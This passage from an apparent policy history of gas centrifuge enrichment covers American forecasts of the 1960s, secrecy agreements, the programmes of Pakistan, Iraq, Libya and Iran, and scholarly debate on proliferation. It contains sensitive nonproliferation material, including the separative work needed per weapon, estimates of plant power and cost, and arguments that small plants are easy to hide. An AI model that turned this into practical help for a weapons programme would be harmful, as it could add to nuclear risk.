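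The analysts also compared power needs. A small centrifuge plant would run on four megawatts, while a gaseous diffusion plant would take hundreds of megawatts or perhaps thousands. This exaggerates the difference, because the plants would not produce the same amount. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, the World Nuclear Association's figure for diffusion, 100 megawatts running all year would produce about 350,000 SWU, enough for roughly 70 weapons at 25 kg of enriched uranium each. Four megawatts of diffusion would produce about 14,000 SWU, enough for nearly three weapons. But the comparison was fair for a country that wanted only a few weapons, because even a small diffusion plant needs a very long chain of steps, so the country would have had to build something large or find another method.

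AEC staff also compared the centrifuge with the plutonium route. Reactors were proven, but they needed more specialised equipment, more labour and more uranium, and they were difficult to hide. The staff judged the centrifuge "slightly more attractive" to a country that wanted a weapon.

The forecast was weakest on how to go from a single centrifuge to a working plant. One centrifuge produces very little, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. The Union Carbide analysts had seen no sign that anyone had successfully run even two connected centrifuges. They considered connecting them a problem of plant design and process control that a competent country could solve, but in February 1960 they had no experiment to support that opinion.

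### A small trial and a longer forecast

The AEC soon funded the experiment. Its staff had proposed an expanded programme costing $2 million a year, partly because they feared losing technological leadership to the Germans. The division responsible for production preferred a smaller project to test whether a group of centrifuges would work as a cascade, because it considered this test necessary for judging the proliferation risk. The commission seems to have approved something close to the smaller version, and Union Carbide began work later in 1960.

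The company's team never had more than 15 people. According to Kemp's account in the National Security Archive collection, within 15 months it had mastered the machine, learned to make every component itself, and built and run a cascade at 80% efficiency. This removed the main technical doubt of the 1960 study. The team's quick progress from Zippe's design also fits Kemp's view that a sound design was the missing element in the wartime project.

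In March 1964 Union Carbide nevertheless issued a revised study in which most of the estimates were longer. Officials removed these estimates from the full report before releasing it, but the figures survive in a summary that the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent to the White House in November 1965.

| Class of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
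|---|---|---|---|
| X (West Germany, Sweden, Japan) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y (Israel, Brazil, India) | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Z (Egypt, Cuba, Peru, Pakistan) | About 8 years, with help from a class X country | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with technical advisers and imported equipment |

Most of the difference arises because the 1964 analysts, unlike those in 1960, made separate estimates for countries that knew something of American progress and countries that did not. Their estimates for countries with that knowledge are close to the 1960 ones: the same for class X, half a year longer for class Y and a year longer for class Z. The long estimates are for countries without it, a case that had become more realistic because the leading Western programmes had by then gone secret.

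The remaining increase is harder to explain because much of the report is still classified. The analysts may have learned from the construction of a working cascade which steps took time. They also assumed in 1964 that class Y countries would have to import some equipment.

The trial's 15 months and the forecasts' 5 to 9 years covered different tasks. Union Carbide's team only had to show that a cascade worked, and it had the Soviet design, American suppliers and an employer with long experience of enrichment. A country in the forecasts had to start a programme, train people, build a production plant and run it until it had enough uranium for a weapon. The trial was therefore strong evidence about how difficult the engineering was, but weaker evidence about how soon a new nuclear state might appear.

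The 1964 analysts were more confident than before that the plants could be concealed, writing that hiding them "should present no problem". In April 1961 A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, had studied how inspectors might enforce a ban on producing weapons material. He rated the chances of finding a hidden centrifuge plant as "very poor", because it would be small, use little power and hold little uranium.

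### Brazil's three centrifuges

The United States had tried to stop the spread of centrifuges even before it considered them promising. In June 1954 an American diplomat in Rio de Janeiro reported that Brazil's National Research Council had secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about the technology from Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on Germany's wartime nuclear project. Brazil was also openly trying to buy three small centrifuges from a German firm, and the purchase required permission from the Allied authorities still governing the occupied country.

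Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015) follows the case through the State Department's files. Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who led the Brazilian effort, went with Groth to the American High Commissioner and insisted that the purpose was peaceful. The State Department held that the sale was "contrary to U.S. interests", and in November 1954 the Allied board that supervised such exports rejected it. Burr has found no record of the department's reasons, but he thinks it would have objected to almost any country acquiring this technology while no international rules existed, and that Brazil's recent nationalist government may have added to the distrust.

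The three machines would have needed many years to make enough uranium for a bomb. The refusal also did not last. West Germany regained control of its exports, and Brazil received its centrifuges a few years later. By 1960 an American official was calling them "slightly obsolete".

### The secrecy agreement of 1960–61

By 1960, the AEC judged that Germany had the most complete centrifuge programme in the world. The German and Dutch programmes were both unclassified, and both countries wanted to make reactor fuel without depending on the United States. Algie Wells, who directed the AEC's international work, warned that American secrecy would be useless while the Germans worked in the open. Charles Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, worried that China might buy the technology on the open market.

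Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, objected to asking the allies for secrecy. He wrote to a colleague in March 1960 that the idea would cause "terrible problems", because classified nuclear research in West Germany would look like a weapons programme and German industry might suspect the Americans of protecting their monopoly on reactor fuel. Hartman preferred an enrichment plant under international control, or development through Euratom, the European atomic energy community.

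John McCone, the AEC's chairman, eventually came to support the agreement strongly, but he doubted that it would last. He told Secretary of State Christian Herter that export controls and secrecy could work only "for a while". For the long term, he suggested flooding the market with cheap American reactor fuel to discourage new producers. Burr points out that McCone never explained how this would restrain a government that wanted weapons. In August McCone told a congressional committee that industrial countries such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges if they chose, and that controlling the secret might be almost impossible, though he still thought it "worth trying".

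American officials went to Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960. West Germany had promised not to possess nuclear weapons, and a senior diplomat, Karl Carstens, had feared that classifying its research would raise doubts about whether the research was legal. To the Americans' surprise, the German officials accepted their argument about proliferation, but wanted the talks kept quiet. They also needed Britain and the Netherlands to classify the information, because German law did not let them classify what was open in either country.

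The British had already classified their own work and supported the aim, but they questioned whether it was still achievable. They thought a country could use the published literature to connect centrifuges and produce HEU, though not economically. The American team conceded this but cited Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research. He said the Germans had published widely on cascades and on how gas behaves in centrifuges, but the practical know-how for building the machines was not public, and restricting that might be enough.

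The talks became public in August, when the trade publication *Nucleonics Week* printed an accurate account of them, which infuriated the Germans. In October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran front-page stories on the centrifuge, under headlines such as "Cheaper A-Bomb Process is Threat to Arms Control". Time's *Atoms at Retail* quoted Senator Albert Gore Sr., a member of the congressional committee, as saying that weapons-grade material was now within the reach of "not just a few but of many nations". The effort to keep the details secret had publicized the method's potential around the world.

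On 13 October West Germany announced its decision to classify, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. The four governments called their understanding a gentlemen's agreement and never signed a treaty. When the Americans later tried to formalise it, the Germans strongly opposed them, probably to keep their freedom of action.

### What secrecy could delay

Union Carbide's revised forecast estimated how much American secrecy would delay other countries. Without knowledge of American work, a class X country would take three years longer and a class Y country about two. A class Z country could not succeed without that knowledge, and would also need advisers and imported equipment. By these estimates, secrecy could slow an industrial state somewhat and hinder a poor one more, as long as nobody helped the poor one.

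The officials who designed the policy did not claim much more for it. Charles Sullivan, the State Department adviser on the negotiating team, told Congress that the aim was to classify "any further developments". Earlier results had been published, and the Soviet Union already had the technology. Groth, who disliked state secrecy, told the AEC that the policy came a bit late and might be of marginal use.

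A policy that protects only new developments is better suited to commercial competition than to preventing a country from building its first weapon. A company selling reactor fuel needs efficient machines because its rivals have them, but a government that wants enough uranium for one bomb can accept poor machines and pay more for each SWU. The British objection was therefore stronger than the reply to it. Kistemaker was right that know-how takes time to acquire, but the trial had shown that 15 people with a sound starting design could do so in little over a year.

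An AEC task force reviewed the policy around January 1967. The commission had guarded the technology closely, clearing no more than 600 people for centrifuge information through 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and about half a million for nuclear weapons. The task force wanted the controls to continue. It warned that the AEC's latest machines could increase the number of nuclear states and make them emerge sooner, but it could not rule out "significant progress" by a country using only unclassified information. One of the most damaging losses came through espionage, when A. Q. Khan took Dutch designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

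Kemp goes further than the task force, arguing that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. He cites the secret American and British studies in support, but the American forecasts only partly support him. They predicted that many countries would succeed, but in 1964 they excluded class Z countries working alone. Kemp answers that manufacturing has improved since then. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology was once a real barrier that slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He adds that some states still fail because they cannot run a research programme, a weakness that export controls did not create and cannot preserve.

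If that dating is right, the agreement was useful for perhaps ten to twenty-five years. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from secrecy, because most countries that could have built centrifuges in those years did not want nuclear weapons.

### How centrifuges replaced diffusion

The AEC's forecasters also expected centrifuges to compete commercially. In 1960 General Electric estimated that the United States could have a centrifuge plant within five years that matched the AEC's prices. The technology was ready for industry somewhat later, and the main Western producer was Urenco, a European company. British, Dutch and German partners founded it in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

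Diffusion plants kept running much longer than their electricity use would suggest. Russia phased out diffusion in 1992, France in 2012 and the United States in 2013, when the Paducah plant closed after 60 years. The old plants were durable and their construction was already paid for, so a new centrifuge plant had to compete with their running costs alone. The World Nuclear Association reports that electricity made up 70% of the production cost at Paducah, which made such a plant vulnerable once rivals had a cheaper method.

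The diffusion plant at Tricastin in France could do 10.8 million SWU a year and used most of the output of a neighbouring four-reactor nuclear power station rated at 3,660 megawatts. The centrifuge plant that replaced it reached 7.5 million SWU a year in 2016. At 50 kWh per SWU, that takes an average of about 43 megawatts. Centrifuge plants are also economic at a smaller size, which lets an owner start with a modest plant and add to it, and makes them practical for a country that wants only a little enriched uranium.

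### Why the market price is a poor guide to a programme's cost

The price of enrichment has risen as well as fallen while the technology improved. According to an investor filing by Centrus (2026), an American enrichment company, the spot price reached $163 per SWU in April 2009, fell to $34 by August 2018, and rose to a record $200 by the end of 2025, where it still stood in June 2026.

The Fukushima accident in Japan, which reduced demand for reactor fuel, was a major cause of the fall in enrichment prices after 2011. Stopping and restarting centrifuges is expensive, so operators kept them running and sold the surplus. Centrus attributes the recovery since 2022 mainly to the war in Ukraine and renewed interest in nuclear power. World enrichment capacity exceeds demand, but there is too little for buyers who exclude Russia's. Centrifuges were no worse in 2026 than in 2018, but the separative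 work for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium would have cost about $170,000 at the 2018 price and just over $1 million at the 2026 price.

Most customers do not pay the spot price. Many fuel contracts run for years, so the average price they pay moves more slowly than the spot price. American utilities paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, up from $97.66 the year before, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026).

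None of these prices includes the cost of becoming a producer. A commercial enricher spreads the cost of its plant over millions of SWU and decades of sales, and in a glut it may sell at prices too low to pay for a new plant. A weapon programme's plant may produce only a few thousand SWU a year.

Milan quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. If such a plant did 5,050 SWU a year for ten years, its construction would add about $400 to the cost of each SWU. If it stopped after making material for one weapon, construction would add nearly $4,000 per SWU, about twenty times the record market price.

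New capacity is expensive even for an experienced company. In July 2026 Centrus signed a $900 million contract with the US government to install enrichment capacity in Ohio and deliver one tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75% by July 2032. With tails at 0.3%, that tonne takes about 38,000 SWU, worth $7.6 million at the spot price. Nearly all the money is for the plant, which Centrus will keep. The plant is a licensed commercial facility, far larger than a small weapon programme would need, so its price doesn't show what such a programme would cost either. Kemp's estimate of $20 million is closer to the right scale, but it is for builders who already have the necessary expertise.

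## Pakistan and the other national centrifuge programmes

Pakistan is the clearest case of a country that gained nuclear weapons because of centrifuges. In the 1970s it had little industry and could not have built a plant like K-25. Using centrifuges, it produced weapons-grade uranium within about ten years, at a reported cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. About twenty countries have worked on centrifuges, but Pakistan is the only one known to have made its first nuclear weapons from uranium enriched in them.

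### Pakistan's route to weapons-grade uranium

Pakistan first planned to use plutonium, but its suppliers pulled out after India's nuclear test of 1974. Canada, which had sold Pakistan a power reactor, ended its cooperation when Pakistan refused full safeguards. France later withdrew from a project to build a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and Pakistan, working alone, did not finish the plant until the early 2000s (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025, *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*).

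Centrifuges gave Pakistan another option. According to the Nuclear Museum, the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had worked on enrichment for Urenco in the Netherlands for four years. Khan writes in *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment* that he met Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto during a family holiday in December 1976 and agreed to stay in Pakistan. He spent six frustrating months as an adviser to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, threatened to leave, and was then given an independent project to run. The Nuclear Museum says he was running the laboratories at Kahuta in 1976, so his date for the meeting is probably a year late.

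By Khan's account, the work then went quickly. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) quotes a television interview in which he said that the centrifuges first enriched uranium on 6 April 1978 and reached 90% by early 1983. He also said that on 10 December 1984 he wrote to General Zia, who then ruled Pakistan, that the country could explode a weapon at a week's notice. But according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, American intelligence believed that Pakistan did not enrich uranium above 5% until 1985 and first made HEU in 1986.

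Khan had a reason to prefer early dates, because his laboratories and the Atomic Energy Commission competed for the credit. But in the mid-1980s, Pakistan had a reason to appear slower than it was. *Pakistan moves closer to making atomic bomb*, a newspaper report of March 1985, says the United States had told Zia it would view enrichment above 5% with concern, and cites a Pakistani source who put the level below that. Counting from 1976, Pakistan took seven years to reach weapons-grade uranium by Khan's dates, or ten to reach HEU by the American ones.

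Both figures are close to the American forecasts of the 1960s. In 1964 the Union Carbide analysts estimated that Pakistan would need about nine years if it had American know-how, technical advisers and imported equipment. Dutch designs, Khan's experience and purchases abroad gave Pakistan rough equivalents of all three. The forecasters were right that a country with little industry could do it with help, though one country's result can't confirm their reasoning.

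### Cost and staff

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Pakistan has never published the cost of its nuclear programme. The low figures come from Pakistanis who may have wanted to show how little they had spent. Shahryar Khan, a senior diplomat, put the cost of Kahuta at less than $150 million, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. A. Q. Khan said in a 2012 broadcast that the programme had cost $250 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Dr Qadeer Khan pays tribute to ZAB for promoting nuclear programme* (2012).

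If Pakistan spent the $150 million in the early 1980s, the sum would be about $330 million to $420 million in 2012 dollars, or a twenty-fifth to a twentieth of what the United States spent on K-25. Even if the true cost was several times higher, Kahuta was much cheaper than K-25.

An arsenal costs far more than the uranium for the first weapons. Mian and Ramana, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, estimate that Pakistan spent about $2.5 billion a year on nuclear weapons in the early 2010s, ten times Khan's figure for the programme. By then Pakistan had added new reactors, reprocessing plants and bomb designs. Cheaper enrichment made it easier to cross the fixed danger threshold but did much less to reduce the cost of competing with an established nuclear power.

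Khan's laboratories employed 3,000 people by March 1985, according to the newspaper report. That was a quarter of the 12,000 K-25 had employed, but far more than the 15 who had built Union Carbide's trial cascade. Khan says that by 1983 the laboratories were working on a weapon as well as enriching uranium. He also put speed ahead of cost, much as Groves had. He started the research, the pilot plant and the full plant at the same time, instead of finishing each before beginning the next. His staff were buying equipment and drawing up plans for the main plant while they were still making the first prototypes.

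### What the stolen designs contributed

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) that stolen designs slowed Pakistan down, although they are usually thought to have given it a short cut. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan had intended to build a simpler centrifuge, and changing to Khan's more complicated one meant revising all its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took an average of two.

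The difference of four years probably overstates the delay. Some of the countries that developed their own machines may have had much stronger industries than Pakistan, and completing a design is only part of building a plant. A more complicated centrifuge does more separative work, so a plant needs fewer of them. Along with the stolen information, Pakistan gained someone who had seen a working programme and could persuade a prime minister to support one. Grape and colleagues credit the stolen information with opening the uranium route. Without it, Pakistan might have had a simpler machine sooner or kept its centrifuge project small.

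Pakistan relied on foreign suppliers for many parts it could not make, and other governments could watch and obstruct those suppliers. Khan says that Western embargoes then led his staff to make even sophisticated equipment at home, and he calls the result an indigenous effort. Montgomery thinks the change was slow and the effort much less independent than Khan claims. Export controls probably made the programme slower and more expensive, but they did not stop Pakistan from producing weapons-grade uranium. Grape and colleagues point out that the controls also made illicit networks more attractive to Pakistan.

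### Kemp's comparison of centrifuge programmes

Since Pakistan had so much foreign help, its success is weak evidence of what a country could do alone. Kemp's 2014 study compared the histories of a wider group of centrifuge programmes and assessed what a country needs to build the basic machine. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. The MIT News interview mentions 21 programmes, while the abstract of Kemp's paper refers to twenty countries. The figures would agree if one country had run two programmes.

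Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks many or most developing countries could arguably now match those resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Citing the same study, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. The two counts may measure different things, because a country could receive help and still use few people and simple tools.

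In this comparison, "without outside help" means that no government or black-market supplier provided the technology. A country could still draw on published work. Jenkins notes that the necessary information has long been public, and Zippe had rebuilt the Soviet machine in an unclassified American project. Kemp claims that a country can combine this public knowledge with ordinary manufacturing to make a centrifuge that is poor by commercial standards but good enough to enrich uranium for a weapon.

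The record supports this claim better for industrial countries than for poor ones. Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, and the American forecasters had already put Sweden in their most capable class. Kemp extends the result to nearly all states on the grounds that manufacturing has generally improved since the 1960s. That is plausible, because the basic machine has stayed the same while ordinary workshops have improved. But his cases are countries that chose to start a centrifuge programme, and governments are more likely to start one when they expect to succeed. Countries that never tried might therefore have succeeded less often.

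Kemp also argues that a secret plant is very hard to find. In a passage Milan reproduces, he writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. The claim about power is consistent with the figures for modern machines. At Holdren's higher estimate of 150 kWh per SWU, a plant doing 5,050 SWU a year would draw an average of about 86 kilowatts. Older machines would use more, but still too little for analysts to find the plant by tracing its electricity, which is how the CIA found the Soviet diffusion plant.

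Analysts have other clues, however. According to Montgomery, heat from the building probably helped reveal Kangson, a secret enrichment site in North Korea. Purchases of specialised parts have exposed other programmes. Grape and colleagues found that outsiders had usually suspected a country's weapons programme before it was disclosed, even if they knew few details. These programmes were all eventually discovered, so we can't infer from them how many small plants might have stayed hidden. Kemp worries most about a country that buys nothing unusual and builds only what it needs for a few weapons. Iran is a harder case for concealment because other governments watched it closely.

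### The $20 million plant and K-25

In the same passage, Kemp estimates that such a plant could cost as little as $20 million, much less than Pakistan reportedly spent on Kahuta.

K-25 cost $8.2 billion in 2012 dollars, about 410 times Kemp's $20 million estimate, but that ratio is misleading because the United States built K-25 to do far more work. A mature diffusion plant using the full 238 megawatts of K-25's power station all year would do about 830,000 SWU, enough for roughly 165 weapons at 5,050 SWU each. At that output, K-25 would have cost about $50 million for each weapon's worth of annual capacity, two and a half times Kemp's estimate.

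The wartime plant did not perform that well. If it had done only a fifth as much work, the cost would have been about $250 million for each weapon's worth of annual capacity, or twelve times Kemp's figure. Both calculations show that most of the factor of 410 could come from the difference in size. But they don't measure the real saving, because K-25's capacity in 1945 is uncertain and the plant did not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade that year.

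The figures also cover different kinds of spending. The K-25 figure includes the cost of haste and some operating costs, while Kemp's leaves out what a country might spend on failed designs, training or a plant that never worked properly.

The biggest change was that a useful plant could be much smaller. A country that wanted one weapon a year could not build a small fraction of K-25, but it could build a centrifuge plant of roughly the capacity it needed. The technology therefore helped poor countries far more than one would expect from the saving per SWU.

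### Iraq and Libya

Iraq's failure to produce HEU suggests that money and equipment were not the only obstacles. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, claimed that a country with $100 million could become a nuclear power. Jacques Hymans (2013) counters in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that Iraq spent about ten times that during the 1980s without producing any HEU.

After Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in 1981, Iraq turned from plutonium to enrichment. According to Grape and colleagues, it first chose electromagnetic separation, the method of the wartime Y-12 plant. It also explored gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment and centrifuges, and a small group of Germans supplied centrifuge designs. After nearly a decade, the programme had made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, called it "a spectacular failure" and thought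 it was among the most expensive industrial projects in history for the amount of material produced.

Historians disagree about how close Iraq was to a weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its programme in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA concluded that Iraq might have had its first bomb, made with uranium it had enriched itself, in 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks this overestimated Iraq's progress. He says Iraqi scientists were enthusiastic at first, after the Israeli attack, but Saddam Hussein's government distrusted them and set them against one another. He also says the government depended on foreign suppliers who exploited it.

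Iraq's programme is strong evidence that a government can waste a large nuclear budget, but weaker evidence about how difficult centrifuges are. Iraq put much of its effort into a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War as too expensive. Kemp could reasonably argue that Iraq failed partly because it did not concentrate on the cheap technology. But choosing the right technology is part of managing a programme, and Iraq's leaders did it badly.

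Libya chose centrifuges, and in 1997 it bought a complete set of equipment for an industrial-scale plant from Khan's black-market network. It had made almost no progress when Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003. Hymans reports that inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Khan said that Libya and Iran lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained workers and technical knowledge. Montgomery adds that Gaddafi may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, which would have given his staff less reason to overcome its problems.

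### Management and the record since 1970

Hymans counted 17 projects in which a country's leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about 17 years on average. He argues that if technical difficulty had been the main obstacle, the later projects should have been faster and more successful.

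Wealth doesn't explain the pattern either. The countries that failed were richer when they started their projects, with an average income of $5,520 per person in 1990 international dollars, compared with $3,773 for the countries that succeeded.

Hymans instead blames management. In the successful early projects, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work. Many later projects took place in what he calls neopatrimonial states, where a ruler governs through personal loyalty and can easily overrule technical staff. A ruler who badly wants a bomb may interfere more and so delay it. Hymans claims that such states will usually take longer and fail more often, not that they can never succeed.

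Hymans's most useful comparison is China, which was poor, isolated and politically unstable, and used the more demanding diffusion method. It still tested a weapon in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected his experts from political interference. Management was not China's only advantage, because it also had Soviet assistance until 1960. But its programme was organised enough to succeed with an expensive technology, whereas Iraq later failed even though cheaper methods were available.

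Hymans and Kemp seem to contradict each other, but they counted different things.

| | Kemp | Hymans |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 or 21 centrifuge programmes | 17 projects to build a nuclear weapon |
| Result counted | Acquiring centrifuges with minimal resources | A nuclear test or a usable weapon |
| Number that achieved it | 14 | 10 |
| Main obstacle today | A state's ability to run research, in a few cases | Poor management, in most cases |

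Kemp's count can include a country as a success even if it never tried to make a weapon, while Hymans's can include one as a failure because it used another technology, lost a war or gave up under pressure. By the 1970s, many well-organised industrial states had also decided against nuclear weapons, so a larger share of attempts came from poorer and more isolated governments. The success rate could therefore fall even as the work became easier.

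Kemp accepts part of the argument about management. He told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, and that such weaknesses will limit a small group of countries in the future. Nextgov reports that he also thinks export controls can make those weaknesses worse. Hymans, however, expects poor management to hold back most governments that want a bomb, while Kemp expects most to succeed with the basic centrifuge. The ten weapons projects since 1970 are too few to show whether Hymans or Kemp is right about the next one, but they are strong evidence against the idea that a small budget is enough.

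### Know-how that does not travel with the equipment

Montgomery's explanation concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and can't fully write down. A government that buys a centrifuge or a drawing does not get the designers' judgement with it. Its staff may not recognise a mistake, especially in a complicated machine, and the design may require materials or skills that the country lacks.

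He divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, a country gains access to the technology, which others can hinder with export controls or sabotage. In adoption, the country gets it working. In integration, the country fits it into a larger programme. In stabilisation, other countries try to limit the effects of a technology that has already spread, for example through stronger norms, confidence-building measures or arms control. Libya completed diffusion but barely began adoption. Pakistan completed the first three stages, but its rival uranium and plutonium programmes interfered with each other.

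Montgomery criticises Pakistan for giving Khan little or no oversight. Hymans, however, thinks technical staff need independence from political leaders, and Khan said his project began to work only after it escaped the bureaucracy. Independence may have both helped Pakistan produce uranium and left Khan free to sell the technology to others.

Montgomery claims that the spread of centrifuges helped to prevent proliferation. Countries that bought Khan's designs inherited their faults. Because the buyers all used similar parts, intelligence services could recognise the purchases and trace the network. American and British agencies had penetrated it well before they intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. Knowledge of the machines later helped with sabotage in Iran.

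The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that buying Khan's technology was often slow and made a country easier to detect. But if simpler programmes took only two years without such help, as Kemp estimates, a country that avoided the black market might do better and attract less attention. Montgomery's own comparison therefore partly supports Kemp's warning. Grape and colleagues also disagree with Montgomery about Iran, where they consider Khan's help crucial to the programme's rapid success.

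North Korea is another difficulty for the claim. It used plutonium in its first test in 2006, so Khan's network did not noticeably speed up its first weapon. But it chose a better Pakistani design than Libya and Iran did, and Montgomery thinks it was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Kemp told MIT News that his research with the security consultant Joshua Pollack, based on public sources, suggested North Korea might have evaded import restrictions by learning to make centrifuge equipment at home. Centrifuges then let North Korea expand its arsenal. Grape and colleagues consider its enrichment programme capable of supplying many times more warheads than its plutonium reactor.

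Carlson (2022), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, is also more cautious than Kemp. He writes that the difficulty of developing enrichment or reprocessing "remains a major obstacle to nuclear proliferation". Carlson's claim is compatible with much of Kemp's evidence if the obstacle is organising the work and learning to do it reliably, but it conflicts with Kemp's view that nearly every state now has what it needs.

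Montgomery expects newer technologies, including 3D printing, satellite imaging and AI, each to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. AI might help a country develop centrifuge parts, for example, but it could also help analysts find the factory. Past responses support his scepticism about sudden change, since governments strengthened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme and again after discovering Khan's network. But those responses came after the programmes had made progress, and the next one may not be quick enough.

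### Capable states and armed states

Nuclear latency is being able to make a nuclear weapon but not having made one, and it is much more common than possession. Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kemp's study covers twenty countries that worked on centrifuges, so at least 11 of them have no nuclear weapons today. Not all of those without weapons could make one soon, since they include Libya. In 2004 a United Nations panel estimated that more than forty countries could build a bomb within a few years, but Hymans, who cites the estimate, thinks it greatly overstates their ability.

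Most of the nine nuclear-armed states built their first weapon without the centrifuge. China used uranium from a diffusion plant, and most of the others used plutonium. South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons, enriched uranium with an inefficient method of its own. It had centrifuge designs from Urenco but did not use them in the weapons programme. Pakistan is therefore the only clear example of a country that used the centrifuge to get its first weapon.

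The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is one possible reason for this gap. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has joined it and promised not to acquire them. Jenkins counts nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining, and says all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a weapon. This account overstates the treaty's success, because North Korea joined in 1985, violated its commitments, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

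Enforcement can't explain much of the early restraint, either. Hymans notes that inspections and export restrictions were weak until the early 1990s, and that neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence discovered Iraq's large programme before the Gulf War. The treaty may have mattered mainly because a government that had decided against nuclear weapons could use it to reassure its neighbours and receive the same assurance from them. Sweden, for example, dropped its remaining weapons plans when it signed in 1968.

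Alliances better explain why some of the most capable countries have not built weapons. Kemp told MIT News that many states would risk valuable economic and security ties with the United States by building one. West Germany promised in 1954, before the NPT existed, not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it depended on its allies for protection. Kemp sees the difficult cases as states with few such ties or with powerful enemies.

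According to Khan, Pakistan's leaders decided not to test a nuclear weapon in the mid-1980s because the United States was sending them arms and money during the war in Afghanistan. They waited until 1998, after India had tested again. American support may have delayed the test, but it did not persuade Pakistan to stop enriching uranium. Pakistan had a nuclear rival next door and no alliance that removed the threat.

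A lack of motive fits the widest range of cases. Montgomery thinks it helped stop Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring nuclear weapons, and Brazil and Argentina from going much further than that. Hymans adds that nuclear weapons are useless for almost all military purposes and increasingly make a government look dangerous rather than prudent. He notes that the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea did not set off the wave of imitation that many experts had predicted.

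Scientists also have their own motives. Josip Broz Tito ordered Yugoslavia's scientists, many of whom had trained in the West, to build a bomb. Some used their foreign contacts to resist the project, and thousands of scientists and engineers moved abroad for better careers. The programme gradually collapsed. Hymans argues from this case that openness can slow a weapons programme by giving skilled people alternatives, though openness also helped Khan.

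Montgomery warns that motive is hard to study, and there is a risk of inferring it from the result. If we assume that every country that stopped lacked motivation, no case could disprove the explanation. The three explanations also overlap. A country under American protection has less need for a bomb, so it gives up little by signing the treaty. Alliances and weak motives probably mattered more at first, because they explain restraint that began before the treaty had effective inspections. The treaty has since made a change of mind easier to detect and its consequences more serious.

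Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of attack or desire for status. He would keep export controls, because they restrict access to better centrifuges and other routes to a weapon. But a state can reverse a political choice to hold back sooner than it could overcome a technical obstacle. A country that already enriches uranium for its reactors has done most of the separative work for weapons-grade material. Carlson notes that such a country can build the enrichment plant openly and decide later what to use it for.

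## Iran's enrichment programme

Iran bought centrifuge designs from the same network as Libya but, unlike Libya, learned to build the machines by the thousand. By June 2025 it had 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about a dozen weapons if enriched a little further, but it still had no weapon. The enrichment plants were cheap for a government. Iran has lost far more to sanctions, sabotage and war than it spent on them, so approaching a weapon can become more expensive overall even as enrichment gets cheaper.

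### From bought designs to 60%

Iran's nuclear programme began with a research reactor that the United States supplied in 1967, and it stalled after the 1979 revolution, according to AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline*. A. Q. Khan's network sold Iran centrifuge designs and parts from the late 1980s. Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, also traces two of Iran's later models to a Pakistani design. Iran tried laser enrichment on a small scale but chose centrifuges for its plants.

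Iran built the first of these plants, at Natanz, in secret. Western intelligence services and an Iranian opposition group revealed it in August 2002. In October 2003 Iran suspended enrichment under international pressure, while negotiating with Britain, France and Germany. The IAEA later found that Iran had run a coordinated nuclear weapons programme between 1999 and 2003 and had developed several components of a weapon. Information that Israel published in 2018 indicated that Iran had kept a team of weapon experts together after 2003.

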